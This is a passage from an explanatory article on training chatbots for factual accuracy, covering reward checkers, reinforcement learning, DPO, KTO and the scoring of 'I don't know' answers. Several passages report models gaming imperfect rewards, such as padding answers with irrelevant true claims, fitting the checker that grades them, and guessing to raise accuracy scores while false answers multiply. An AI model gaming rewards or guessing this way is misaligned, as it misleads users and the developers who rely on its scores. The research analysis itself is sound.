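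Matching programs mostly err by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form. Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based mathematics checkers accept an answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but on average they recognise only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions they recognise only 35% to 58%. Small details make a large difference. Four versions of widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

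Looser rules recover some of these answers but also accept some wrong ones. When grading their trained models, Fan's team counted a match if the reply contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained the reply. If the reference answer were "March 12", both "March" and "March 12 or March 21" would match. A language model can do the matching instead, but in one comparison on mathematics problems it accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) recommends using rules where they work well, and combining them with a model where they miss too many right answers.

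Even exact matching can fail in two ways. If the developer copied the reference answer from the misprinted page, every "March 21" earns the full reward and every "March 12" earns nothing. A program that reads only the final answer also ignores any false statements around it.

Software tests and proof checkers need no reference answer, but they work only for programs and formal mathematics. A test suite accepts a faulty program if no test triggers the fault. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. Inspection showed that about half of these programs were faulty, while the rest were correct even though they had failed the larger set.

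Lean, a widely used proof checker, verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't verify that the statement means the same as the original question in English. An audit of five collections of formal problems reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were true for trivial reasons and others that nobody could prove. At checking the proof itself, a proof checker is far more reliable than a language model. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, picked the valid proof over a flawed one between 46% and 72% of the time, depending on the kind of flaw.

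### Documents and word counts

Most factual questions, such as when a bridge opened, can't be settled by proof, so a checker needs documents. VeriScore splits a long answer into claims and compares each with ten web search results. It can handle almost any subject that people have written about. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited it in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

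The audit measured whether the evidence supported a claim, which can differ from whether the claim was true. VeriScore gives a true claim with no retrieved support the same label as a false one, so the correct date for an obscure bridge would probably fail. The share of supported claims also depends on the documents used. It fell by about 20 percentage points when Amatya's team checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results.

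Document checkers also accept claims that are true but irrelevant. One training method that Amatya's team reproduced bases its reward mainly on S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number with support. The bridge description, with three supported claims out of four, scores 3/5, or 0.60. Deleting the false date would raise this to 3/4, or 0.75. Keeping the false date and adding four true remarks about steel arches would raise it to 7/9, or 0.78, so padding raises the reward more than removing the error does. The method also rewards relevance, but that term had little influence, and 36% of the resulting model's biographies contained supported claims that didn't address the request.

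A careless reader can also take a document to support a false claim. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a source that lists 1949 as the publication date of the novel *1984*. An answer saying that Orwell wrote the book in 1949 seems to match the source, but he wrote it in 1948. The paper's reward model, built at Tencent for questions that come with supporting documents, evaluates an answer sentence by sentence. It first predicts whether the documents support the sentence, then generates reasoning about what that implies, and finally predicts whether the sentence is true. Human annotators labelled the training sentences in the same order, using web searches and reference works to check whether each was true.

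Ma's team used the F1 score to measure how well different reward models found wrong sentences. F1 combines the share of wrong sentences that a model flags with the share of flagged sentences that are wrong. Training on sentence labels instead of whole-answer labels raised the score from 0.26 to 0.32, and the full method scored 0.34. If the two shares were equal, a score of 0.34 would mean that the model missed about two-thirds of the wrong sentences and that about two-thirds of the sentences it flagged were correct.

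Reward models can also learn without human judgements. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one trained on the base model's own claims after an outside check had found support for them.

All of these methods take time when a training run needs thousands of checks. Fan's team developed CorVer, which scores sentences by counting instead of reading. A small language model extracts the subject and object of each sentence, and a search index counts how often their words occur near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence scores −0.2 if the count is zero, −0.1 if it is 1 to 4, 0 if it is 5 to 19, and +0.1 if it is 20 or more. In a hand-checked sample of 700 sentences, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20.

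The method suits short statements about people, places and works that Wikipedia covers. It discards the relation between subject and object, so it would probably reward "Napoleon was born in Paris" because the two names often appear together, even though he was born in Corsica. It would also give the two sentences about the bridge the same reward. When a name or date contains capitalised words, CorVer searches only for those words, so "March 12" and "March 21" would both become "March".

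Fan's team therefore uses the word counts alongside a larger reward for the final answer, normally +2 if it matches a reference and −1 if it doesn't. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a small Llama model trained with both rewards answered 66.2% correctly. It scored 59.6% when trained without the word counts and 59.0% when trained without the reference answers. Training two Qwen models took under two hours on average, compared with ten hours for the closest competing method, which uses a language model to check each sentence against evidence.

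## Updating the chatbot from right and wrong answers

Once an answer has a reward, the developer needs a rule for turning that reward into changes to the chatbot's parameters. Under the basic reinforcement learning rule, if a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, the average update is the supervised fine-tuning update multiplied by the model's chance of answering correctly. Training therefore changes the model's answers a lot on facts it sometimes gets right and very little on facts it never learned. Other methods use the same rewards without having the chatbot write new answers throughout training, but each has a known weakness.

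### The policy-gradient update

Engineers call the model's answer probabilities its policy. A policy-gradient method changes the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The average reward on one question is

J = sum of P(i) × r(i) over all answers i

where P(i) is the probability of answer i and r(i) is its reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, J is the chance of a correct answer, so raising the average reward means raising accuracy, which *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) treats as the whole aim of this kind of training.

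In the Alder Street example, J is 0.3. Each answer again has a score z that determines its probability. Engineers call these scores logits, which keeps them distinct from the scores a reward model gives. The push on each logit is

push on z(i) = P(i) × (r(i) − J)

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Supervised push | Policy-gradient push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 12 | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 | +0.21 |
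| March 21 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.18 |
| "I don't know" | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.03 |

Supervised training raises ln P(March 12), while the policy gradient raises P(March 12), the chance of being right. The slope of P is always P times the slope of ln P, so every policy-gradient push is P times the supervised one, which here is 0.3 times.

A real model has too many possible answers to add up, so training relies on samples. In REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method, the model writes an answer, and training applies the update that supervised fine-tuning on that answer would make, multiplied by the reward. Three times in ten, the model writes "March 12" and gets the full supervised update. The other seven times, the reward is 0 and nothing changes. The average update is again +0.21, −0.18 and −0.03.

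The match with supervised training holds only on average over many samples, and only if a single wording counts as correct. Suppose the model's probability of 0.3 is split into 0.2 on "March 12" and 0.1 on "12 March", and the scorer accepts both. The policy gradient raises "March 12" by 0.14 and "12 March" by 0.07. Supervised training on "March 12" raises that wording by 0.8 and lowers the equally correct "12 March" by 0.1.

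Errors in the marks change the pushes. If raters approve the correct date 95% of the time, the wrong date 40% of the time and "I don't know" never, J is 0.525 and the pushes become +0.13, −0.08 and −0.05. Training still favours the right date, but more weakly. If every rater relies on the misprinted page and approves the wrong date, "March 21", every time, both dates become more likely but the wrong one gains more, with a push of +0.07 against +0.02 for the correct date and −0.09 for "I don't know".

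### Facts the model rarely gets right

The two methods differ most on facts the model hardly ever produces.

| Chance of a correct answer | Supervised push on it | Policy-gradient push on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

When the model has a 0.01 chance of giving the right answer, the push from supervised training is a hundred times larger than the push from reinforcement learning. For the Mill Lane bridge, where the model had about one chance in 1,800 of guessing July 8, it is about 1,800 times larger. Because reinforcement learning has so little effect on such facts, it avoids most of the harm that supervised training on unfamiliar facts can do, but it also can't be relied on to teach the date.

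When the chance of a correct answer is 0.01, the average push is small because about 99 answers in a hundred have no effect, but the correct one gets a push of 0.99. That push makes another correct answer more likely, so progress can speed up once it starts. It starts only when the model writes a correct answer, which is more likely if it writes many answers.

### Baselines and GRPO

Plain REINFORCE is noisy because seven in ten answers to the Alder Street question leave the model unchanged. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, normally the average reward, from each reward. With a baseline of 0.3, a correct answer counts as +0.7 and any other answer as −0.3. When the model writes "March 21", training now lowers that date's logit by 0.12 and raises the logits of "March 12" by 0.09 and "I don't know" by 0.03.

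The baseline leaves the average pushes exactly the same, because pushing towards each answer in proportion to how often the model already writes it changes nothing on average. But it does reduce noise. The variance of the push on "March 12" falls from 0.103 to 0.034, so the developer needs about a third as many samples for the same precision.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm used in InstructGPT's last stage, trains a second model to predict the reward and uses its predictions as the baseline. PPO also makes several updates from each batch of answers, and it stops adjusting a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set fraction. With a limit of 20%, PPO stops raising a probability that started at 0.30 once it reaches 0.36.

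GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs no second model. The chatbot writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's reward is compared with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If three answers out of ten are correct, the mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.46. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.53 and each incorrect answer gets −0.65. Training then multiplies each answer's push by its advantage instead of its raw reward.

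Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare successes. In a group of 16 answers with one correct, the correct answer gets an advantage of +3.9. But if all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the chatbot learns nothing from the group. When the chance of a correct answer is 0.01, this happens 85% of the time. Averaged over many groups of 16, the push on the correct answer is about 0.037, which is nearly four times the plain policy gradient's push but 27 times smaller than the supervised one.

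### The KL penalty

Developers often add a charge for moving the model's probabilities away from those of its starting version. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL

KL = sum of P(i) × ln(P(i) / P_start(i))

where β sets the size of the charge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained to judge, so a chatbot that drifts too far will get unreliable rewards. The penalty also preserves variety, since a model that only maximised reward could end up giving one high-scoring answer every time.

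The best possible probabilities under this penalty, P(i), are proportional to P_start(i) × e^(r(i)/β). The odds of a correct answer therefore grow by a factor of e^(1/β). With β at 1, the probability of "March 12" would rise from 0.3 to 0.54, and with β at 0.5 it would rise to 0.76. "March 21" would remain six times as likely as "I don't know". With β at 0.1, even a correct answer that started at 0.01 would end above 0.99. A weak penalty therefore allows the model to recover a rare fact, but it is difficult to get the model to write the fact in the first place.

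The penalty protects the starting version's errors along with everything else it learned. It makes most sense when the rewards come from a reward model. Where a program can check each answer, as in mathematics, developers often make the penalty tiny or drop it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which dropping it improved results.

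### Which words earned the reward

Usually, every token in an answer gets the same reward. When a rater marks the four-claim description of the Alder Street bridge "incorrect", training with a baseline lowers the probability of every token in it, including those in the three true claims.

Averaging over many answers gradually shows which token causes the error. In the short answers, "March" is followed by "12" or "21". A third of the answers that start with "March" are correct, while "I don't know" never earns a reward, so training raises the logit of "March" by 0.03 on average. At the next token, it raises the logit of "12" by 0.2 and lowers that of "21" by 0.2, so nearly all the learning happens at the token that decides whether the answer is true. A single "March 21" doesn't show which token was wrong, and training on it lowers the logit of "March" as well. Long answers contain many more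 tokens that could have caused a low reward, so they need more samples.

A more direct solution is to mark each claim separately. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, had the model split its own answers into statements and compare each with retrieved documents. The model labelled the statements on a five-step scale from correct to wrong, with separate labels for hedged statements and for those it couldn't verify. They attached a positive or negative reward to the token where each statement ended. A second reward for informative sentences discouraged the model from declining to answer or saying very little.

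Researchers used statement-level rewards to train Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts. The average share of correct statements on HotpotQA rose from 65% to 71%. On biographies, which weren't part of the training, false statements fell from 12.5 to 11.0 per answer while correct ones barely changed, but the model answered 79% of requests instead of 84%. Over three test sets, statement-level rewards raised the average score from 0.639 to 0.686, while training on ranked pairs of whole answers raised it to 0.645. Only one of the two methods had the model keep writing new answers during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of marking single statements.

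### Keeping only the model's correct answers

The simplest alternative is filtered self-training, also known as rejection fine-tuning. The model answers each question several times, the developer discards every answer not marked correct, and supervised fine-tuning uses the rest. For K kept answers, the loss is

loss = −(1/K) × sum of ln P(answer | question) over the kept answers

If the developer generated new answers after every small update and averaged over all of them, including the discarded ones, this would be REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0. Developers usually make many updates on each batch of answers instead, which saves computation but lets the model overfit to that batch.

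The method's main weakness is that the kept answers come mostly from questions the model already tends to get right. A question it gets right 95% of the time contributes nineteen times as many answers as one it gets right 5% of the time, and one it never gets right contributes none. The method also keeps lucky guesses, and by discarding wrong answers it loses the record of the model's most common mistakes.

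### Lowering the probability of wrong answers

The obvious way to use a wrong answer is to reverse the supervised loss and train the model to make ln P(wrong answer) as low as possible. The push on the wrong answer's logit is then −(1 − P), which is −0.4 for "March 21" and approaches −1 as the answer becomes less likely. Because the push never fades, training can keep lowering ln P indefinitely and may damage the rest of the model in the process.

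Unlikelihood training avoids this with a different loss:

loss = −ln(1 − P(wrong answer | question))

The push on a wrong answer is now −P, so it shrinks towards zero as the answer's probability falls. On the Alder Street question, the push is −0.6 on "March 21" (the wrong date), +0.45 on "March 12" (the correct date) and +0.15 on "I don't know". One full step would lower the probability of "March 21" from 0.6 to 0.36, and raise "March 12" from 0.3 to 0.51 and "I don't know" from 0.1 to 0.13.

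This works less well token by token, which is how developers normally apply it, because the loss penalises what the right and wrong answers have in common as well as what makes one of them wrong. The wrong answer begins with "March", which is correct but gets a push of −0.9 because its probability is 0.9. The token "21" gets a push of only −0.67. After one full step, the correct date would have a probability of 0.39 and "I don't know" would have 0.40, four times its starting value.

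Zhu and colleagues showed that when training penalises a token in a wrong answer, the other tokens gain probability in proportion to how likely they already were. To test the effect of this, they gave correct answers a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −1, and trained copies of a Qwen mathematics model on only correct answers, only incorrect answers, or both. The training set had 7,500 problems from the MATH collection, with eight answers to each. The table gives results on MATH's test problems.

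| Training signal | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Penalising wrong answers produced most of the improvement, even though the model never trained on a correct solution. Training only on correct answers made the model repeat solutions it had already found, and it could no longer solve some problems even in 256 attempts.

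Mathematics suits this method because a model's second or third choice is often right. The same is true of the Alder Street question, where "March 12" is the most likely alternative to "March 21". For the Mill Lane bridge, a reward of −1 for an invented date would lower that date and raise "I don't know" by 0.8, because the model gives that reply 80% of the time. This helps only if "I don't know" doesn't receive the same penalty. If the model never said "I don't know", the increase would be spread over 364 other dates.

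*Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested the method outside mathematics. Where a model was already strong, training on either correct or incorrect answers worked. On logic puzzles, where the models were weak, training on correct answers alone did better. Questions about obscure facts are probably more like the puzzles than the mathematics, but the experiments didn't include factual questions.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors. By that reasoning, marking "March 21" wrong is more useful than marking "February 30" wrong, which the model would hardly ever write.

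*NFT* (2025) uses wrong answers more indirectly. A model's answers to a question are a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, and the developer can estimate the proportions by sampling. If the overall mixture is known, a description of the wrong answers implies a description of the right ones. *NFT* therefore fits the wrong answers with a supervised-style loss, written so that a better fit improves the model of correct answers.

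### DPO for pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, learns from pairs in which a rater preferred one answer to the other. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the KL-penalised objective. The formula for the best probabilities can be turned around to give the reward:

r(i) = β × ln(P(i) / P_start(i)) + a constant for the question

The Bradley–Terry model predicts a rater's choice from the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the chatbot's own probabilities, with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)):

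loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(P(chosen)/P_start(chosen)) − ln(P(rejected)/P_start(rejected))])

Developers can minimise this loss on a fixed set of pairs, with no reward model and no new answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves the term "reinforcement learning" for training on answers that the model writes during training, so DPO on a fixed set doesn't count. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the change is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov's team found that without this weighting, the model could degenerate into producing useless text. In their tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

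Training can make the correct answer less likely, a known failure that occurs because the loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the other's. Suppose a rater prefers the correct date, "March 12", to "March 21", and β is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69. If training lowers the probability of "March 12" from 0.3 to 0.1 and that of "March 21" from 0.6 to 0.01, the loss falls to 0.55 even though the correct date is now less likely. The combined probability of all other answers rises from 0.1 to 0.89.

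Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and it is common. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the probabilities of both answers often fall. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on test questions not used in training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) showed that it can occur even in training on a single prompt with one-word answers. The effect is harmless if the probability moves to another way of saying the right thing, but it can also move to answers with the opposite meaning.

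Training on pairs that differ only in a fact may be especially likely to lower the probability of the chosen answer, because *DPO-Shift* lists similarity between the two answers as one cause of that fall. But such pairs also show most clearly which statement is wrong, and Ye's team found that similar summaries improved factual consistency more than dissimilar ones. A developer who uses them can monitor the chosen answer's probability during training and stop if it falls.

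### KTO for single marks

KTO is a similar method for answers that have a single mark each. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. For each answer, let the shift be ln(P/P_start), which measures how much likelier the answer has become since training began. The reference point is the average shift over the model's own answers. As *SLIME* (2026) sets out, the losses are

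marked correct: λ_C × (1 − σ(β × (shift − reference)))

marked incorrect: λ_I × σ(β × (shift − reference))

Training raises correct answers above the reference point and lowers incorrect ones below it. The weights λ_C and λ_I let a developer compensate when many more answers are marked correct than incorrect, or the reverse. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes KTO as a variant of logistic regression, the standard method for sorting items into two classes.

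Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one "desirable" and one "undesirable" answer. On models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or exceeded DPO, and could match it with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. This is encouraging for developers who have only correct/incorrect marks, which are cheaper to collect than comparisons. But GPT-4 judged most of the answers on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, so the results are weak evidence about factual accuracy. Splitting pairs also creates a new kind of labelling error, because the better of two false answers is labelled "desirable".

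The weakness of the KTO loss is that it flattens out at both ends, so its push is strongest when an answer's shift is near the reference point. Suppose β is 1, the reference is 0, and training on other questions has lowered the probability of "March 12" from 0.3 to 0.0003. The multiplier on the supervised push has then fallen from 0.25 to about 0.001, so a "correct" mark barely raises the answer's probability. The same flattening limits the damage from a mistaken "correct" mark on an answer the model has firmly learned to avoid.

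### FactTune and RLSR

FactTune was the best-known early attempt to use DPO for factual accuracy. In earlier work, human marking had cost about $2,000 for 505 biographies. At that price, marking FactTune's 2,880 training biographies would have cost about $11,000. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) avoided this expense in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* by using a program to split each answer into claims and check them against Wikipedia. In each pair of answers to the same prompt, the one with the larger share of supported claims became the chosen answer.

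The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models and tested how accurately they wrote about 125 people and 100 medical conditions that had not appeared in training. The abstract reports 53% fewer factual errors in biographies and 50% fewer in medical answers than Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own chatbot version of Llama. In the results table, the error rate falls from 22.6% to 12.0% for biographies, a 47% reduction, and from 38.1% to 19.1% for medical answers, a 50% reduction.

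Those figures compare two separately trained chatbots. When Tian's team applied FactTune to Llama-2-Chat itself, the error rate fell by only about 21% for biographies and 13% for medical answers. The team used the same automatic checker to choose the training pairs and measure the result, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that the checker marks as correct. GPT-4 also rated the most accurate version as more fluent than a model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning in only 33 of 100 cases.

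A second version of FactTune used no documents. It asked the model each question 20 times and treated agreement among the answers as a sign of truth. In biographies written by Llama-2, 78% of claims were correct with this version, compared with 69% after supervised fine-tuning and 88% with the version that used Wikipedia. But a model that usually answered "March 21" to a question would be rewarded for repeating that date even if it was wrong.

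In *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025), the reward came from human-written answers rather than from marks. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a separate program measured how close each was in meaning to the human answer. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a win rate of 26.3% after this training, 21.0% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data, and 30.7% after both methods in turn.

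TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, gave a different ranking. On another training set, the Qwen model scored 56.4 before training, 48.9 after supervised fine-tuning and 57.9 after RLSR with the stronger of two similarity measures. Using both methods gave 52.2. RLSR's advantage for this model was mostly that it avoided the drop seen with supervised fine-tuning. But supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised a Llama model's score from 45.2 to 49.2. RLSR's reward is poorly suited to teaching exact facts, because an answer with "March 21" is very close in meaning to one with "March 12".

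### Recall of facts the model already has

*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison on factual questions. The researchers told three open models to answer without reasoning first, and trained each with four methods. A larger model judged every answer right or wrong. The researchers removed test questions that covered the same facts as the training questions, so a model couldn't improve by memorising answers. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions drawn from real Google searches.

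| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.5% | 25.4% | 23.7% |
| Filtered self-training | 36.7% | 25.3% | 27.0% |
| DPO | 30.5% | 23.1% | 22.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% |

Replacing GRPO with PPO gave similar results. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 34.6% to 49.6%. Training on one set of questions also improved results on others, which suggests that the models became better at recall in general.

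The gains came mainly from facts the models could already produce occasionally. Before training, Yang's team asked the model each test question 128 times. Among the questions it normally got wrong, reinforcement learning fixed about 52% of those it had answered correctly 9 to 16 times, but only 6% to 13% of those it had got wrong every time. When the untrained models had 256 attempts at each question, they came close to the trained ones.

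Results from different groups of training questions qualify the example with a chance of 0.01. Questions with no correct answer in 128 attempts made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone surprisingly produced 83% of the full gain, compared with 31% for questions that the model usually got right. A fact with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt has a 28% chance of never appearing in 128 attempts, so a fact that never appeared may still be in the model. Training generates many more answers, and GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage. Learning from that success also seems to help the model recall other facts.

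No method made a meaningful difference on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard questions on which the untrained models scored between 3.6% and 5.4%, apparently because correct answers were too rare to learn from. The wording condition also matters in practice. When the researchers rewarded only exact matches with the reference answer, Llama reached 32.1% on Natural Questions instead of 46.4%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage over filtered self-training to learning from wrong answers. That may overstate their role, because with rewards of 1 and 0, subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. Lower noise, GRPO's extra weight on rare successes and fewer repeated updates on old answers could all contribute. The accuracy figures also don't show how often a model declined to answer. Giving a reward of 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know" encourages guessing, so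 some of the extra correct answers could have come with extra false ones.

### Five methods on one base model

Amatya and colleagues got much weaker results in a broader test, in which they trained the same Llama 3.1 8B model with five published methods for improving factual accuracy. FLAME uses DPO and FactAlign uses KTO, both on fixed sets of answers. KnowRL uses GRPO, FactGRPO uses a variant of it, and FAITH uses PPO.

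None of the methods substantially improved results on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, biographies or general factual requests. The only statistically significant gain, apart from one caused by FAITH's one-word answers, was 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether a method used fixed or fresh answers made little difference. On the short questions, accuracy changed by at most 0.7 percentage points between each method's preliminary supervised stage and the finished model. FactGRPO's final stage corrected 38 of the 817 TruthfulQA answers and made 42 others wrong.

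Neither study found a clear benefit on SimpleQA. Yang's team rewarded only the correctness of short answers, while most of the five methods Amatya's team tested also rewarded format, detail or relevance. Amatya's team adjusted only a small set of added parameters, trained each model once and gave some methods far less training than their developers had. FactGRPO got about a tenth of its published amount of training, so its poor result is weak evidence against the method.

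Its SimpleQA figures show that accuracy alone can be misleading. The untrained model answered 3.4% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 81%. The FactGRPO model answered 5.2% correctly but declined only 41%, so its share of wrong answers rose from 15% to 53% of all questions.

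## Scoring an answer of "I don't know"

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else trains a chatbot to guess, because a guess sometimes scores a point and "I don't know" never does. Developers can change this by penalizing wrong answers or giving credit for abstaining. In experiments, such rewards have cut the number of false answers by roughly half, and sometimes by more. They have also made some models refuse every question, including ones they could answer.

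### Penalties and the threshold for answering

The policy-gradient rule multiplies each answer's probability by the difference between its reward and the average reward. The table shows this calculation for the Alder Street question with two sets of rewards.

| Answer | Probability | Push with 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | Push with +1 for correct, −1 for wrong, 0 for abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
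| March 12 (correct) | 0.3 | +0.21 | +0.39 |
| March 21 (wrong) | 0.6 | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| "I don't know" | 0.1 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

"I don't know" earns 0 with or without the penalty. Without the penalty, the average reward is 0.3, so abstaining does worse than average and becomes less likely. With the penalty, the average is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so abstaining does better than average and becomes more likely. The penalty has a larger effect for the Mill Lane bridge, where the model says "I don't know" 80% of the time, and the push on that answer changes from just below zero to +0.16.

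How large the penalty should be depends on how sure the developer wants the model to be before it answers. If a wrong answer costs λ and the model's answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if

p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ at 1 the threshold is 50%, and with λ at 3 it is 75%. A developer who wants a threshold of t can set the penalty λ to t/(1 − t). Giving t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. The threshold is only the minimum confidence for answering, so a perfectly calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 75% sure could still be wrong in up to a quarter of its answers.

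Raters can recognise "I don't know" without looking anything up, but the threshold also depends on how they label the other answers. Suppose they approve 95% of true answers and 40% of false ones, as in the earlier example. If an answer has probability p of being right, its probability of approval is 0.40 + 0.55p, and training compares that figure with λ/(1 + λ).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold with perfect labels | Threshold with these raters |
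| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 18% |
| 3 | 75% | 64% |
| 9 | 90% | 91% |

With these raters and a penalty of 1, a chatbot would gain by giving an answer that is probably wrong. A penalty of about 2.1 would restore the 50% threshold, but the developer would need to know the raters' error rates to choose it. The crowdworkers in Hosking's study would have approved at least 79% of the false texts they saw. With raters like them, even a penalty of 3 would leave every guess scoring better on average than "I don't know".

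### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that hallucinations survive later training largely because of how the field grades models. Most popular tests give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention. Under that rule, a model should never abstain if any answer has some chance of being right. Suppose two models are identical except that one always abstains when unsure and the other guesses. When asked for birthdays that neither has seen, the guessing model would gain about one point for every 364 false statements and rank higher. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, so they tend to favour models that guess.

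The proposal in the 2025 paper is to keep the existing tests but penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper misprints this penalty as 2.) A good model would then guess when there is no penalty and say "I don't know" when the penalty is high.

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On the ordinary test this reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, a version of the method improved the score at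 every penalty, including zero. Without the method, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. All four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues argue that new scoring rules are needed even though tests for hallucination already exist, because a few such tests can't outweigh the many that penalize saying "I don't know". They also doubt that web search will solve the problem, because a search sometimes finds nothing, and guessing then still scores better than abstaining.

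A more practical difficulty is that the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but point out that if the question states the penalty, a single model can do well at any penalty, even an arbitrary one. They also acknowledge that "correct", "wrong" and "I don't know" don't cover hedged answers or long answers with one false claim, but they consider three categories better than two.

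The argument doesn't establish how much hallucination the tests have caused. In a talk about the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, co-author Santosh Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The later experiment showed that a scoring rule can change which method looks best, but the experimenters didn't train a model under the new rule.

### GPT-4's calibration before and after later training

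To abstain at the right times, a model needs some measure of how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues reprint a figure from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report that compares the model's calibration on four-option multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 was well calibrated before that training and clearly less so afterwards.

Rewarding only correct answers could have this effect. Suppose a calibrated model gives the four options probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. It gets the most reward by choosing the first option every time, so training pushes that option's probability towards 100%, even though it is correct only 40% of the time. GPT-4's training also rewarded other qualities, so this is at best part of the explanation. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and the test didn't offer "I don't know" as an option.

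The pretraining bound also implies that a model must lose some calibration to stop inventing arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest a different goal, which they call behavioural calibration. For any stated threshold, the model should answer if its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstain if it is below.

### TruthRL's three rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with the simplest reward that penalises wrong answers, giving +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. It used GRPO, which scores each response relative to the others in its group. In a group of one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the abstention therefore gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. If abstaining also scored −1, the two rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group.

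The researchers, mostly at Meta, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, both with and without retrieved documents. A larger language model judged the answers. These are Llama's results on CRAG's test questions, as percentages of all questions:

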